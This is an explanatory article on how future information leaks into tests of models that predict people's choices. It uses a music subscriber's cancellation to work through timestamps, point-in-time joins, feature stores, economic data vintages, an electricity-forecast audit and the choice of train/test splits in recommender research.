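# Keeping future information away from systems that predict human decisions

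## What does it mean for a predictor to know only the past?

Companies, universities and laboratories use statistical models to predict individual people's choices, such as whether a customer will leave, which song a listener will play next, or whether a student will drop a course. They mostly test these models on past choices, because the outcomes are already recorded. But the records also contain information that nobody could have known before the choice. If any of that information reaches the model, even indirectly, the model will seem to predict choices when it is partly using their outcomes, a problem data scientists call leakage.

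Suppose a music service claims that its model can predict which subscribers will cancel. One subscriber cancels on 5 March at 10:00. The company offers as evidence a score showing a 94% chance that she would cancel, dated 4 March at 09:00, 25 hours earlier. But the company produced that score in April by running the model on stored data as if the date were 4 March, a procedure known as a backtest. The score's value as evidence depends on which data the model used.

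### Five times on one timeline

| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 March, 11:20 | She phones support about the price, and the agent files the call under "billing question". |
| 3 March, 02:00 | The monthly charge to her card fails, for the fourth month running. |
| 4 March, 09:00 | The model must answer. |
| 4 March, 14:00 | The bank's report of the failed charge reaches the company's database. |
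| 5 March, 10:00 | She cancels. |
| 7 March, 16:00 | A supervisor refiles the call of 2 March under "cancellation risk". |
| 8 March, midnight | The week that began on 2 March ends. |
| 9 March, 03:00 | An overnight job stores her listening total for that week, under the date 2 March. |

*Decision time* is when the person makes the choice being predicted, here 5 March at 10:00. *Prediction time* is when the system must make its prediction, here 4 March at 09:00, and the system may use only information known by then. If she looked up the cancellation terms on the evening of 4 March, the system may not use that fact, even though the lookup came before her decision.

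*Event time* (database specialists call it "valid time") is when the thing a record describes happened. *Recorded time* ("transaction time") is when the record, in its present form, entered the database. The failed charge has an event time of 3 March and a recorded time of 4 March at 14:00. An analyst who works in April and keeps every record with an event time before the prediction will count this charge as a fourth missed payment, although the company's database showed only three at 09:00 on 4 March. The definition of recorded time includes "in its present form" because records can be changed after they are entered. The agent logged the support call within minutes, but the category that the analyst sees in April dates from 7 March, when the supervisor changed it, and may well have done so because the customer had left.

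*Availability time* is the earliest moment at which anyone could have known a value in full. Her listening total is dated 2 March because the company labels each week by its first day, but nobody could have known the total before midnight on 8 March. Recorded time is often the best evidence of availability time, but it can be earlier or later. If the company had copied its call notes into a new database on 20 March, for example, every note would have that date as its recorded time, even though staff had been reading the notes for weeks.

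### Which information is legitimate

The usual definition of leakage, from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), is the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the modeller. The target is whatever the model predicts, and a feature is any value that goes into the prediction. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the target. The reason a customer ticks on a cancellation form is illegitimate for predicting whether she will cancel, but legitimate for predicting, a month later, whether she will come back.

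For forecasts of future choices, legitimacy has a time requirement. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on a system that screens payments for money laundering, restates the 2012 definition with that requirement built in: the offending information is what would not legitimately be available at prediction time. In symbols, let *y* be the target, *x* a feature, *a(x)* the availability time of that feature and *p* the prediction time. Then

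*x* is legitimate for *y* only if *a(x)* ≤ *p*.

A system may use a feature only if someone could have known its full value by the time the prediction was due. This rules out the fourth missed payment, the refiled call, the weekly total and the cancellation itself.

Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, write a similar condition for whole collections of records. Their subject is software that warns universities early in a course which students are likely to fail or withdraw. With *R* for a student's records, τ(*r*) for the time stamp on record *r* and *t* for the cutoff, they define the admissible records and the features as

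*R*(≤*t*) = { *r* in *R* : τ(*r*) ≤ *t* }, and *x* = φ(*R*(≤*t*)).

We restrict a predictor to the past by discarding every record timestamped after the cutoff, then computing the features from the remaining records with a fixed rule φ. The records have to be discarded first because an average over the whole course already includes the later weeks, and filtering afterwards cannot remove their effect.

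Requiring a record to be stamped by the cutoff is weaker than requiring it to be available by then, because the stamp may give the wrong one of the five times. Lê and colleagues face this problem with grades. A student may have submitted an assignment by the cutoff when no one had yet seen a score for it, and their dataset, from the Open University in Britain, has no release dates for grades. They explicitly assume that a score becomes visible on the day of submission. Their general rule is to exclude a field without release dates unless the researcher states an assumption about when it became available.

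Features are only half of it. A model takes in information on two occasions, when its makers fit its parameters and when it computes a score for a particular person. Kaufman and colleagues hold that modellers can avoid leakage by managing their data in a suitable way and then observing what they call a *learn-predict separation*. For a forecast with a date attached, such a separation extends the time condition to learning:

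*a(d)* ≤ *p* for every piece of data *d* that went into fitting the model.

So if the company fitted its model in April on all of March's cancellations, including hers, the score of 94% fails this condition even if nothing is wrong with any feature in her row.

A feature is not legitimate merely because it was recorded before the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, discuss a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient, and if the doctor already knows about the drugs, the prediction is trivial. The subscriber's equivalent would be a note of 2 March in which she told the support agent that she had decided to leave on Thursday. A model may use that note because it was on file in time, but the company could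 hardly present the result as foresight. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging a feature requires knowledge of the field, and they ask researchers to justify their choice of features rather than giving them a general list of bad ones.

A model restricted to past information can still use habit, and a good one should, because people are regular in many of their choices. By 4 March at 09:00 the database held three missed payments, from December, January and February. If people with three missed payments usually cancel, a model can legitimately give her a high score for that reason, even if the score seems uncanny to her. Doing well in a test is therefore not proof of leakage, and a mediocre result does not rule it out, since a weak model can leak too. The leaky model differs from the legitimate one because it used a count of four missed payments when the database held only three.

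### Eight paths to apparent foresight

The table gives eight ways in which the company's model could appear to have foreseen her cancellation.

| Path | What goes wrong | The subscriber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record path | The predictor uses stored values that someone wrote, revised or backdated after prediction time. | The model reads the call of 2 March as "cancellation risk", the category it received on 7 March. |
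| Outcome path | A feature results from the choice, or gives a past outcome before anyone knew it. | Her row contains a "final invoice" field, which the billing system fills in only for people who have cancelled. |
| Training path | Data from after prediction time shaped the model's parameters or the preprocessing. | The company fitted the model on a file that includes her cancellation. |
| Retrieval path | The predictor looks up documents or search rankings that reflect later events. | The system searches the web and finds her post of 6 March about switching to a rival. |
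| Selection path | Someone picked the cases to score with the outcomes known. | The company shows her case and leaves out the people with equally high scores who stayed. |
| Analyst path | Researchers see outcomes and then adjust the model, prompt, metric or exclusions. | An analyst notices that the model missed her, lowers the alarm threshold until it catches her, and reports the new hit rate. |
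| Cue path | The person gives off signals once the choice is made or under way. | The company lets a live version answer at 09:59 on 5 March, when she already has the cancellation page open. |
| Influence path | The prediction, or someone who knows it, affects the choice. | A live version flags her, the flag sets off an email headed "Thinking of leaving us?", and the email gives her the idea. |

A much-cited example of the outcome path comes from medicine. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that used antibiotics as a feature for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the tool's predictions were based in part on the doctors' own suspicions. *REFORMS* adds that such features are easier to miss when a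 model has too many features for anyone to examine each one.

Future information is easier to overlook when it enters through preprocessing than through a single feature. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, treats a later laboratory measurement among the predictors as the most direct case of looking ahead, and preprocessing estimated from future observations as a subtler one. Suppose the music service divides each person's listening hours by the average for the whole year. If a price rise in May drives listening down, that average falls, and a score for 4 March depends on what happened in May, even though no single field in her row looks wrong.

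Language models make leakage through training more likely, because much of their training text describes events they may later have to "predict". *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes measuring this leakage by comparing a model's errors just before and just after the date its training data end. Forecasting skill should change gradually across that date, but memorised answers run out there, so a sudden rise in error suggests leakage. A small rise does not rule out a larger leak, because text about an event can enter the training data late and some outcomes are nearly settled beforehand.

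A model trained only on data from before the prediction cutoff can still find later information if it can search the web. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) discards any search result that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff. Both tests are needed. If the task is to predict whether a subscriber will cancel, a date check would miss an undated profile page that lists the subscriber as a "former member", and a check for the answer would miss a newspaper report from after the cutoff about a wave of cancellations.

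On the analyst path, future information reaches the model through the person who builds it. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list from a data-science fellowship, calls part of this a gray area, because analysts should use their knowledge of a field when designing a model, and some of that knowledge is of how things turned out. Research is more exposed to this problem than competitions are. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that competition organisers withhold the test data from entrants until the end, while a scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model.

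Choosing which cases to report or test can make a model look predictive even when its inputs contain no future information. Suppose the service has 10,000 subscribers, 2% cancel in a given month, and the "model" flags 500 people at random. About ten of them will cancel by chance. The company can publish those ten timelines, each with a warning that preceded the cancellation and used no data from after it, and an outsider who sees only the ten will conclude that the model works. Milder versions occur in research. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work on predicting autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and this made the test easier than diagnosis in practice.

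On the influence path, the prediction changes the outcome, and no information from the future reaches the predictor. If each of the same 500 random flags triggers the email, and the email raises its recipients' cancellation rate from 2% to 6%, about 30 flagged people leave, and flagged subscribers cancel three times as often as the rest. The company scored everyone, left nobody out and used no late data, yet the random flags look predictive because the email caused the extra cancellations. Influence can also make a good prediction look wrong, since a generous discount may keep people who were about to leave and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

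### How common leakage is

No one has counted failures in predicting human decisions specifically. The broadest count comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who gathered 22 papers from 17 scientific fields that document errors in their field's use of machine learning. Leakage appeared in all 22 papers and affected 294 studies in total. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reported 329 affected studies from 20 such papers.

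Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound, because fields use different words for the same errors, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most of the reviewers they drew on had read the papers without checking the code. The total also doesn't give a rate, since they looked for reviews that reported errors. Still, the preprint lists a radiology review that found pitfalls in all 62 papers it examined and a genomics review that found them in 23 of 41.

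The 294 papers cover leakage of every kind. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types, which are different from the eight paths above, and call only one "temporal", in which the test set contains data from before the training set. Some of the other types have nothing to do with time, such as duplicate records on both sides of the split or the lack of a separate test set. Others can involve future information, such as features that result from the outcome, which they class as illegitimate features, and preprocessing on the full dataset, which is its own type. The survey is good evidence that careful researchers often leak information in work that passes peer review, as in the civil-war forecasts that Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed, but it doesn't show how often that information came from the future.

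### Three controls

A *point-in-time snapshot* gives the model the data as they stood at a stated past moment. For example, the subscriber's snapshot for 4 March at 09:00 includes three missed payments and a call about billing. Splitting the data at the time of the decision keeps later decisions out of training. In the strictest form, the *global time split*, the same calendar date applies to everybody, and the model trains on data from before that date and is tested on decisions made after it. A *sealed prediction* is one that the company records before the subscriber chooses and does not show to her, in a form that nobody can alter without being noticed.

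## How does a point-in-time snapshot work, and what gets past it?

Most customer databases can't show what they held last month. When a support agent changes a subscriber's plan from Premium to Free, the new value overwrites the old one. To reconstruct an earlier state, a database has to keep its old rows and store, with every row, both when the event happened and when the database recorded it. Database specialists call this bitemporal storage.

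### Keeping both times

A second subscriber to the music service has paid for the Premium plan since last June. The model must make its prediction at 09:00 on 5 March, and he cancels an hour later. On 9 March an agent moves him to the free plan and backdates the change to 1 March so the company can refund his last month.

A bitemporal table records this change without erasing anything. The database keeps the existing row, "Premium from June onwards", but marks it as superseded on 9 March. It then adds two rows with a recorded time of 9 March, one for Premium from June until 1 March and one for the free plan from 1 March onwards. A query for his plan on 5 March returns "Free" if it uses everything the company now knows, but "Premium" if it uses only the rows that were current in the database at 09:00 that morning. Only the second result is legitimate for the model.

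An as-of join runs the restricted query for thousands of decisions at once. The analyst starts with a list of decisions, each with a person and a prediction time *p*. For every line on the list, the join finds that person's rows in another table, throws out the ones that came too late, and attaches the latest of the rest. With *e(r)* for the event time of a row *r* and *s(r)* for its recorded time, the rule is:

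attach the row with the latest *e(r)* among those with *e(r)* ≤ *p* and *s(r)* ≤ *p*.

If two of the remaining rows have the same event time, because one corrects the other, the join takes the one added later. The same two conditions determine which rows are included in a sum or count, such as the number of failed payments in the past 90 days.

### Four records under three rules

The company holds four relevant records about this subscriber. The last three columns show which of them reach the model if the analyst uses today's table unfiltered, filters on event time alone, or filters on both times.

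| Record | Event time | Recorded time | Today's table | Event time only | Both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support call about the price | 4 March, 15:10 | 4 March, 15:20 | in | in | in |
| Failed payment | 3 March, 02:00 | 6 March, 14:00 | in | in | out |
| Change to the free plan | 1 March (backdated) | 9 March, 11:00 | in | in | out |
| Account flag "closing" | 5 March, 10:05 | 5 March, 10:05 | in | out | out |

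A model given today's table hardly has to predict cancellations, because the billing system sets the flag five minutes after a person cancels. Feathr's *Point-in-time Correctness and Point-in-time Join*, the documentation for a software package that manages model inputs, describes the same mistake with purchases. An analyst studies a moment seven days ago but joins it to a table that already contains what the person bought two days ago.

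Filtering on event time removes the flag, but two of the three remaining records entered the database after he had left, even though none is dated later than the prediction. The failed payment arrived late, as the first subscriber's did, and a model that learns to rely on such records won't have them when it makes live predictions. The backdated plan change is worse. If agents make that change mostly for people who have already left and want a refund, a switch to the free plan on the first of the month will look like an excellent early warning of cancellation in the training data.

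The filter on both times leaves the support call. It also restores the Premium row from June, where today's table would show the free plan instead. A snapshot has to restore old values as well as remove new ones, so deleting the late rows from a current table is not enough.

The distinction applies to more than customer records. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, gives the example of a corrected invoice posted after the forecast cutoff for an earlier sale. It also requires two times for plans, so a promotion needs both the dates it will run and the time its plan became available. A forecaster who joins past sales to the final promotion calendar would be using promotions that nobody had yet announced.

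In practice a model's inputs come from many tables, and one join without a time filter is enough to spoil the result. *RelBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that learn from relational databases, warns that every join behind a complicated feature needs its own time filter. For some of its tasks, including one on the outcomes of clinical studies, the first hand-built features leaked information from the validation data into the training data. Lê and colleagues apply their cutoff to each source table before joining any of them, so no join can bring in later rows.

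A snapshot also needs a rule for records with the same timestamp as the prediction. If a log gives only dates, a record dated 5 March could come before or after a prediction made that morning. *KONTOGRAPH* admits only events strictly before the payment it is scoring, so it excludes even those in the same millisecond. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predictions on changing networks, reports that an evaluation program did the opposite and admitted the new record when times were tied. The audit also reports that the program gives out the results of a time window before the window has closed, a fault that filtering inputs doesn't address.

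### What feature stores do about it

Many companies avoid rewriting these joins for every model by using a feature store, a system that computes and stores input values and supplies them for both training and live predictions. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (Li, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of Microsoft's feature store. One of its examples is a model of customer churn that uses each customer's transactions and complaints over the past 30 days. Every record in the store has an identifier, an event timestamp, a creation timestamp and the feature values. The store keeps every record for training, including recalculated values alongside the old ones, but keeps only each customer's latest record for live predictions. The event timestamp of a daily total is the end of that day, which avoids the problem with the first subscriber's weekly listening total, which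 was filed under the first day of the week.

A join may use only one of the two times even when both are stored. Feast's *Point-in-time joins*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source feature store, explains that the join restricts only the event timestamp by default. If two rows share an event timestamp, the join picks the one created later, so a correction made after the prediction replaces the value that was there at the time. This is the "event time only" column of the table above. An option also requires the creation time to be no later than the prediction, and drops any row without a creation time. Some of the storage systems that Feast works with don't support this option yet and return an error.

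Microsoft's *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join* describes a join that allows for a typical delay in the data by defining a time window for each set of features. For a prediction at time *t*, the join takes the latest value with an event time between *t* minus a look-back limit and *t* minus a source delay, which is the developer's estimate of how long data take to arrive. By default, the delay is zero and the look-back is unlimited.

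The second subscriber's failed payment shows how much depends on that estimate. The payment failed on 3 March at 02:00, and the record reached the database three and a half days later. For a prediction on 5 March at 09:00, a source delay of two days ends the window on 3 March at 09:00, so the failed payment is wrongly included. A delay of three days ends the window on 2 March and excludes it, but also excludes every payment report that arrived promptly on 3 or 4 March. No sensible delay would exclude the plan change, which was entered eight days after its supposed date. The look-back limit can also remove information the model should have. A limit of 90 days, reasonable for listening data, would discard a plan he chose nine months ago and leave the model with a blank.

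An estimated delay works best where lateness is regular and the store has no trustworthy recorded times. With good recorded times, filtering on both event time and recorded time is more exact. But the creation time in a feature store is when the store computed the value, which may be long after the underlying facts came in. Suppose that in April the company creates a feature that counts complaints in the past 30 days, and backfills it by computing a value for every day since January. All of those values have a creation time in April. A join that requires values to have been created before the prediction finds nothing for March, and a join without that requirement may include calls that someone entered late or refiled. The company can avoid both problems by computing the feature for each date from the raw call records that had arrived by that date, but only if those records kept their own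 recorded times.

### Economists and their vintages

Economists faced this problem decades before feature stores, because governments revise their statistics for years. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) traces the revisions to the growth of American output in the first quarter of 1977. The government first put it at 5.2%. By August 1977 the figure was 7.5%, two years later it was 8.9%, and after a general revision in late 1980 it reached 9.6%. It had fallen to 5.6% in the data of February 1986, and was 5.0% in 2000. Comparing only the first and last figures would miss the large revisions in between.

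The two economists, both at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built what they call a real-time data set. It holds the statistics as an analyst would have found them in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. They call each snapshot a vintage. The government had not kept such a series, so they and their assistants typed most of it in from old printed publications, which often didn't make clear when a revision had come out. When they were unsure of a date, they left the figure out. The bank still updates the collection, the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, every month and offers complete vintages as well as first, second and third releases.

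Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, measured how much data revisions affect the forecasts of a simple model that predicts growth over the next year from the previous four quarters. They refitted the model each quarter from 1965 on, once with the vintage available at the time and once with the revised data of August 1999. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the old vintages and 2.40 with the revised data. Hindsight therefore didn't improve accuracy over the whole period, although the two sets of forecasts differed noticeably in some years, such as 1976.

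They were surprised and doubted, with reason, that the result would hold for other kinds of model. They cite earlier work by Diebold and Rudebusch, who found that the index of leading indicators, a figure meant to anticipate turns in the economy, predicts industrial production much worse in real time than after revision. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, report that measures of forecast error can be deceptively low when researchers use the latest data. Revised data may or may not make a model look better than it is, and I would not trust a guess about which without testing the model on both the original and revised data.

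Forecasters must also choose which vintage of a figure to score a forecast against. Croushore and Stark tried three: the 1999 figures, the figures available a year after each forecast period, and the last figures before the next general revision. The errors ranged from 2.38 to 2.85 points depending on that choice, and varied far less with the model's input data. When predicting whether customers will leave, the equivalent choice is whether to count someone who cancels and comes back within a week. *Phorecaster365* allows an old forecast to be scored against late results if the original inputs stay unchanged and a stated rule determines when a result is final.

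### A rule that leaks only in summer

*The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026), an audit of electricity data, shows that a snapshot can be right for only half the year. Traders in Great Britain buy and sell each day's electricity in auctions, the first of which closes at 09:50 the day before delivery. They rely on forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand that a data company produces from weather models several times a day. The audit matched the timestamps of 128,656 of these forecasts, from ten weather-model configurations, to the closing times of two auctions on 1,734 delivery days between January 2022 and September 2026.

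Each forecast in the company's archive has an issue time, when the weather model started running; a publication time, when customers could first see it; and a finalisation time, after which its values stopped changing. Customers look forecasts up by issue time, so a researcher reconstructing what a trader knew will naturally request the latest forecast issued before the auction closed. Alfalah compared this naive rule with one based on publication times and a stricter one based on finalisation times.

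The naive rule fails because forecasts are published hours after their issue time. For six of the ten configurations, it selected a forecast that was still unpublished on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions. This error, the first of three pitfalls in the audit, amounts to treating an event time as a recorded time.

The second comes from a mismatch between clocks. Auctions close by British local time, while the archive uses universal time (UTC), which doesn't change in summer. The morning forecast from the American GFS weather model comes out at about 09:33 UTC. In winter the auction closes 17 minutes later, at 09:50 UTC, and the naive rule is nearly always right. In summer it closes at 08:50 UTC, 43 minutes before the forecast comes out. The naive rule picked an unpublished GFS forecast on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. Using publication times doesn't fix this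 if the researcher leaves the closing time in UTC, and that combination still picked an unpublished GFS forecast on 98.9% of summer days. An earlier version of Alfalah's own data had the same fault on 0.3% of winter days and 74.1% of summer days, so a check of winter days alone would have found almost no errors.

The third pitfall is that the data company revises measured outcomes, such as how much wind power the country generated, and overwrites the old figures. When Alfalah downloaded the same series in June and again in October 2026, the wind figures had changed for each of the 32 days before the first download. Revisions made before the first download had left no record.

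Publication delays also change over time. The morning forecast from the German ICON model came out 2.68 hours after its issue time in late 2021, early enough for the summer auction. By the second half of 2026 the delay was 3.20 hours, and the forecast missed the auction on almost every summer day that year. Code that still used the delay measured in 2021 would now leak future information by including forecasts published after the auction.

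As with the economic data, the leak didn't always make forecasts look more accurate. Alfalah compared the errors of the wrongly chosen forecasts with those of the forecasts the finalisation rule would have chosen. Demand forecasts for the morning auction looked up to 24% more accurate in summer. At the later auction, GFS demand forecasts looked almost 9% less accurate, because the quality of the company's demand forecasts varies over the day for reasons Alfalah could not establish. These are errors in the inputs, from one company and one market, and nobody has yet measured how they affect a trading model. Alfalah also confirmed the meaning of the publication times by watching only three forecasts arrive on one evening.

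### How far this carries over to records of behaviour

The same conditions exist in behavioural logs. Phones store events offline and upload them later, companies run overnight jobs whose finishing times drift, and servers keep UTC while people live by local time. Suppose the music service finishes computing yesterday's listening totals at 07:30 UTC, and a model in Britain must make its prediction at 08:00 local time. In winter, the totals are ready half an hour before the prediction. In summer, 08:00 in London is 07:00 UTC, so a backtest that uses yesterday's totals uses numbers that didn't exist yet. Auditors should check days from both seasons, and check again after each change to the pipeline.

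Customer records differ from weather forecasts and economic statistics in why they arrive late. A weather forecast comes out at 09:33 whether or not a particular trader places an order, and a statistical office doesn't revise its figures for 1977 output because of what one forecaster did. In a customer database, the customer's choice often produces the late record. Agents backdate plans for customers who have left, and supervisors reread those customers' calls. Such records can contain the outcome itself, so I expect leaks in customer data to make models look more accurate than they are more reliably than leaks in electricity data do, though neither Alfalah nor the economists tested that. The electricity archive is also unusually good because it kept a publication time for every forecast, and auctions follow a published timetable. Many companies have neither reliable arrival times for their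 records nor an exact time for the customer's decision.

### What a snapshot leaves open

Filtering on event time and recorded time works only if both are correct. Many tables have a single "last updated" column. When an agent edits a row on 9 March, the stamp moves to 9 March, and a filter for 5 March throws out the whole row, including facts that had been there since June. The opposite error, letting in information that wasn't yet available, is more dangerous. It happens when an engineer imports old files and sets each row's recorded time equal to its event time, which makes every late record look as if it had been entered on time. The safe policy is to leave out anything with a doubtful date, as Croushore and Stark did, but the test then withholds information that a real predictor would have had, and the model may look weaker than it is. Automated tests can find some faulty joins, but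 they can't detect a false timestamp that looks plausible.

A query can't recover history that nobody stored. Croushore and Stark could rebuild theirs because the government had printed its old figures, but a customer database has no such printed record. Old backups may help, and so may archived web pages for public material, though these have gaps and dating problems. Otherwise, the company has no history to recover and can only start keeping one now. Alfalah advises auditing the past with whatever timestamps survive and, from today on, recording each version of every input when it arrives.

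People can also disappear from the table. Many companies eventually delete closed accounts, and privacy law in many countries lets former customers demand deletion. Suppose the service had 10,000 subscribers on 4 March, 1,000 of whom had phoned support in February. Over the following month, 100 of the callers (10%) and 100 of the other 9,000 subscribers (1.1%) cancel. Then 80 of the callers who left, and 10 of the others who left, ask the company to erase their data. An analyst who rebuilds the table in June finds 920 callers, of whom 20 (2.2%) left, compared with 1.0% of the other subscribers. Every remaining row passes both time filters, but the erasure requests made after 4 March have changed the result. Callers were nine times as likely to leave as other subscribers, and now seem only about twice as likely.

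In that example, deletion hides a real pattern. It can also make a model seem to predict better than it does, when the company erases a person from one table but not another. Suppose the profile is deleted but the listening history survives under an account number. Joining the tables then attaches a blank profile to that history, and since only people who left have blank profiles, the model can identify them perfectly. A time filter can't prevent this, because it can only reject values that are present. A partial remedy is to record everyone who is eligible on the prediction date, or at least how many there are. If the company noted on 4 March that it had 10,000 subscribers, an analyst who finds only 9,910 of them in the data in June knows that 90 are missing, but not who they were or why their records are gone.

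Finally, a snapshot controls the data that go into a prediction but not the data that trained the model. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, text written after the date of the supposed forecast can give a language model the answer even if the question never appears in that text. If the music service reads its March call notes with a language model trained on text up to June, the training text may include April newspaper reports about subscribers leaving over its prices. Restoring the notes to their exact state on 5 March does not remove those reports from the training text.

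## Where should the data be divided when every decision has a date?

Anyone who tests a model on past choices has to divide the log into a training set and a test set. The textbook method is to draw the test cases at random. If the choices have dates, a random draw can put July's choices in the training set and June's in the test set. The test result can then be wrong even if every feature came from a point-in-time snapshot.

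### Three ways to divide one log

An online shop wants to predict what each customer will buy next. Ann's last purchase in its log was in June, Ben's was in August and Chloe's was in September. Ben and Chloe both bought an espresso machine that the shop launched on 1 July.

| Purchase | Random split (one draw) | Last-choice split | Global time split at 1 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, 8 May: coffee grinder | train | train | train |
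| Ann, 12 June: filter papers | train | test | train |
| Ben, 20 May: coffee grinder | train | train | train |
| Ben, 15 July: espresso machine | test | train | train |
| Ben, 20 August: milk jug | train | test | test |
| Chloe, 20 July: espresso machine | train | train | train |
| Chloe, 5 August: cups | test | train | test |
| Chloe, 10 September: descaler | train | test | test |

The random split ignores dates. In this draw, the model trains on Ben's August purchase of a milk jug and then has to predict what he bought on 15 July. People mostly buy milk jugs to go with espresso machines, so the August purchase is a clue to the July one.

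The last-choice split, which researchers usually call "leave-one-out", can leak future information because it keeps purchases in order only within each person's history. Recommenders, the programs that suggest products, mostly work by finding people with similar histories, so they can learn from what other people bought later. To predict Ann's purchase of 12 June, the model trains on Ben's purchases from July and Chloe's from July and August. Ann and Ben both own the grinder, and Ben went on to buy the espresso machine, so the model may recommend that machine to Ann 19 days before its launch. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain the leak with a similar three-customer example in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*. The size of the leak differs from person to person. When the model predicts Chloe's descaler, the last purchase in the log, it has no later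 data to learn from.

The global time split trains the model on the five purchases before 1 August and tests it on the three after. When the model predicts Chloe's descaler purchase, its input can include her earlier purchase of cups, because the shop knew about that purchase by then, but its parameters can't be fitted to it. Ann is not in the test because she bought nothing after the split.

Only a minority of published studies split their data by date. Ji and colleagues cite a count of 85 papers on recommenders from leading conferences in 2017–2019, of which 53.7% split at random, 28% held out one interaction per person and 12.3% split at a time point. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, counted 88 papers from the field's main conference in 2020–2022. Of these, 34.1% used random splits, 25% used last-choice splits and 19.5% used a single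 time point, while most of the rest simulated a live system. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, looked only at models that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Of 75 such papers from 2022–2024, 77.3% used last-choice splits and 16% used a global time split. The three counts don't show a trend because they cover different kinds of paper. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a survey of 517 papers, also found that similar labels for splits can conceal different experimental conditions.

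### What later data do to the results

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of later data by keeping the test decisions fixed and changing only the training data. They took ten years of film ratings, business reviews and two kinds of Amazon purchases, and tested four common models on people whose last recorded choice fell in year five. They first trained the models on data up to the end of that year, then added one more year in each run until training covered all ten. They repeated this for year seven.

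When trained on later data, every model began to recommend products that hadn't launched yet. The researchers treated a product's first rating as its launch and asked for 20 recommendations per person. When SASRec, a model that reads purchases in order, was trained on all ten years of data, 1,980 of its 16,580 recommendations (12%) to the Amazon music customers tested in year five were for products that hadn't launched. On film ratings, a simpler model called BPR made this mistake in only 4 of 63,420 recommendations.

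Compared with the first run, changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 38.1% to a rise of 89.5%. Later data can reduce accuracy because a model may recommend products that weren't yet on sale, which the customer can't have bought. The ranking of the models also changed. On Amazon electronics, SASRec ranked last of four in the first run and second when training covered all ten years.

The sizes of these changes are uncertain, partly because the two extremes come from the smallest test sets, which have 652 and 829 decisions. The added years also brought more data overall, six times as much for Amazon music, so some of the gains may come from quantity. The first run also had some leakage, since a model tested on a person's decisions from March of year five had trained on data from the following December. Still, the changes go in both directions, so subtracting a standard amount can't correct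 a leaky score.

Gusak and colleagues tested how much the split affects which model looks best. They trained three kinds of model with 320 combinations of settings on eight datasets, and ranked the results under different splits. Their reference was a global time split in which the model predicts every later choice in turn, using all of that person's earlier choices as input. They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Last-choice splits had an average correlation of 0.71 with the reference, which means that about one pair of models in seven changes places if there are no ties. The correlation was 0.83 for a global split that tested only each person's last choice after the date, and 0.91 for one that tested a randomly picked later choice.

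The reference is a global split, not a live trial, so other global splits were likely to agree with it. When the researchers compared only the best version of each model, last-choice splits ranked the models in nearly the same order as the reference did. The last-choice split therefore seems riskier for estimating a model's accuracy or small differences between models than for picking a clear winner.

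### Choosing the date, and moving it

Researchers need two cutoff dates if they also tune the model's settings. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) gives a typical method. The test period starts once 90% of all interactions have happened. The validation period, in which researchers compare settings, starts once 90% of the interactions before the test period have happened. That leaves 81% of the interactions for training, 9% for validation and 10% for the test.

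The validation period contains the most recent data available for training, but the model doesn't learn from it unless the researchers retrain the model after choosing its settings. On a dataset of beauty products, Gusak and colleagues found that retraining raised one accuracy score from 0.022 to 0.040.

Testing on a fixed percentage of the latest interactions can also produce an odd test. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting datasets, shows that in a popular collection of film ratings the last 10% of interactions cover more than two years, over 76% of the collection's time span. In two shopping datasets every user in the test was new, so the test measured how well the model predicts the choices of people it has not seen before. The test can also leave out most users. In the eight datasets of Gusak and colleagues, only 10% to 44% of users made any choice after the split.

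The first choice after the cutoff date is a poor test on its own. The cutoff usually falls between two visits, so that choice tends to open a new session. On a music service in the same study, the median gap between consecutive choices was 14 seconds, but it was four days before the first choice after the cutoff.

A single cutoff date can also fall in an unusual week. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared a random split with tests on later days for models that predict clicks. It used AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly picked click higher than a randomly picked non-click, with 0.5 for pure guessing. The random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the test on the first day after one cutoff. Over four days after that cutoff, the difference ranged from 0.016 higher to 0.004 lower. On the first day after another cutoff, it was under 0.001 in either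 direction.

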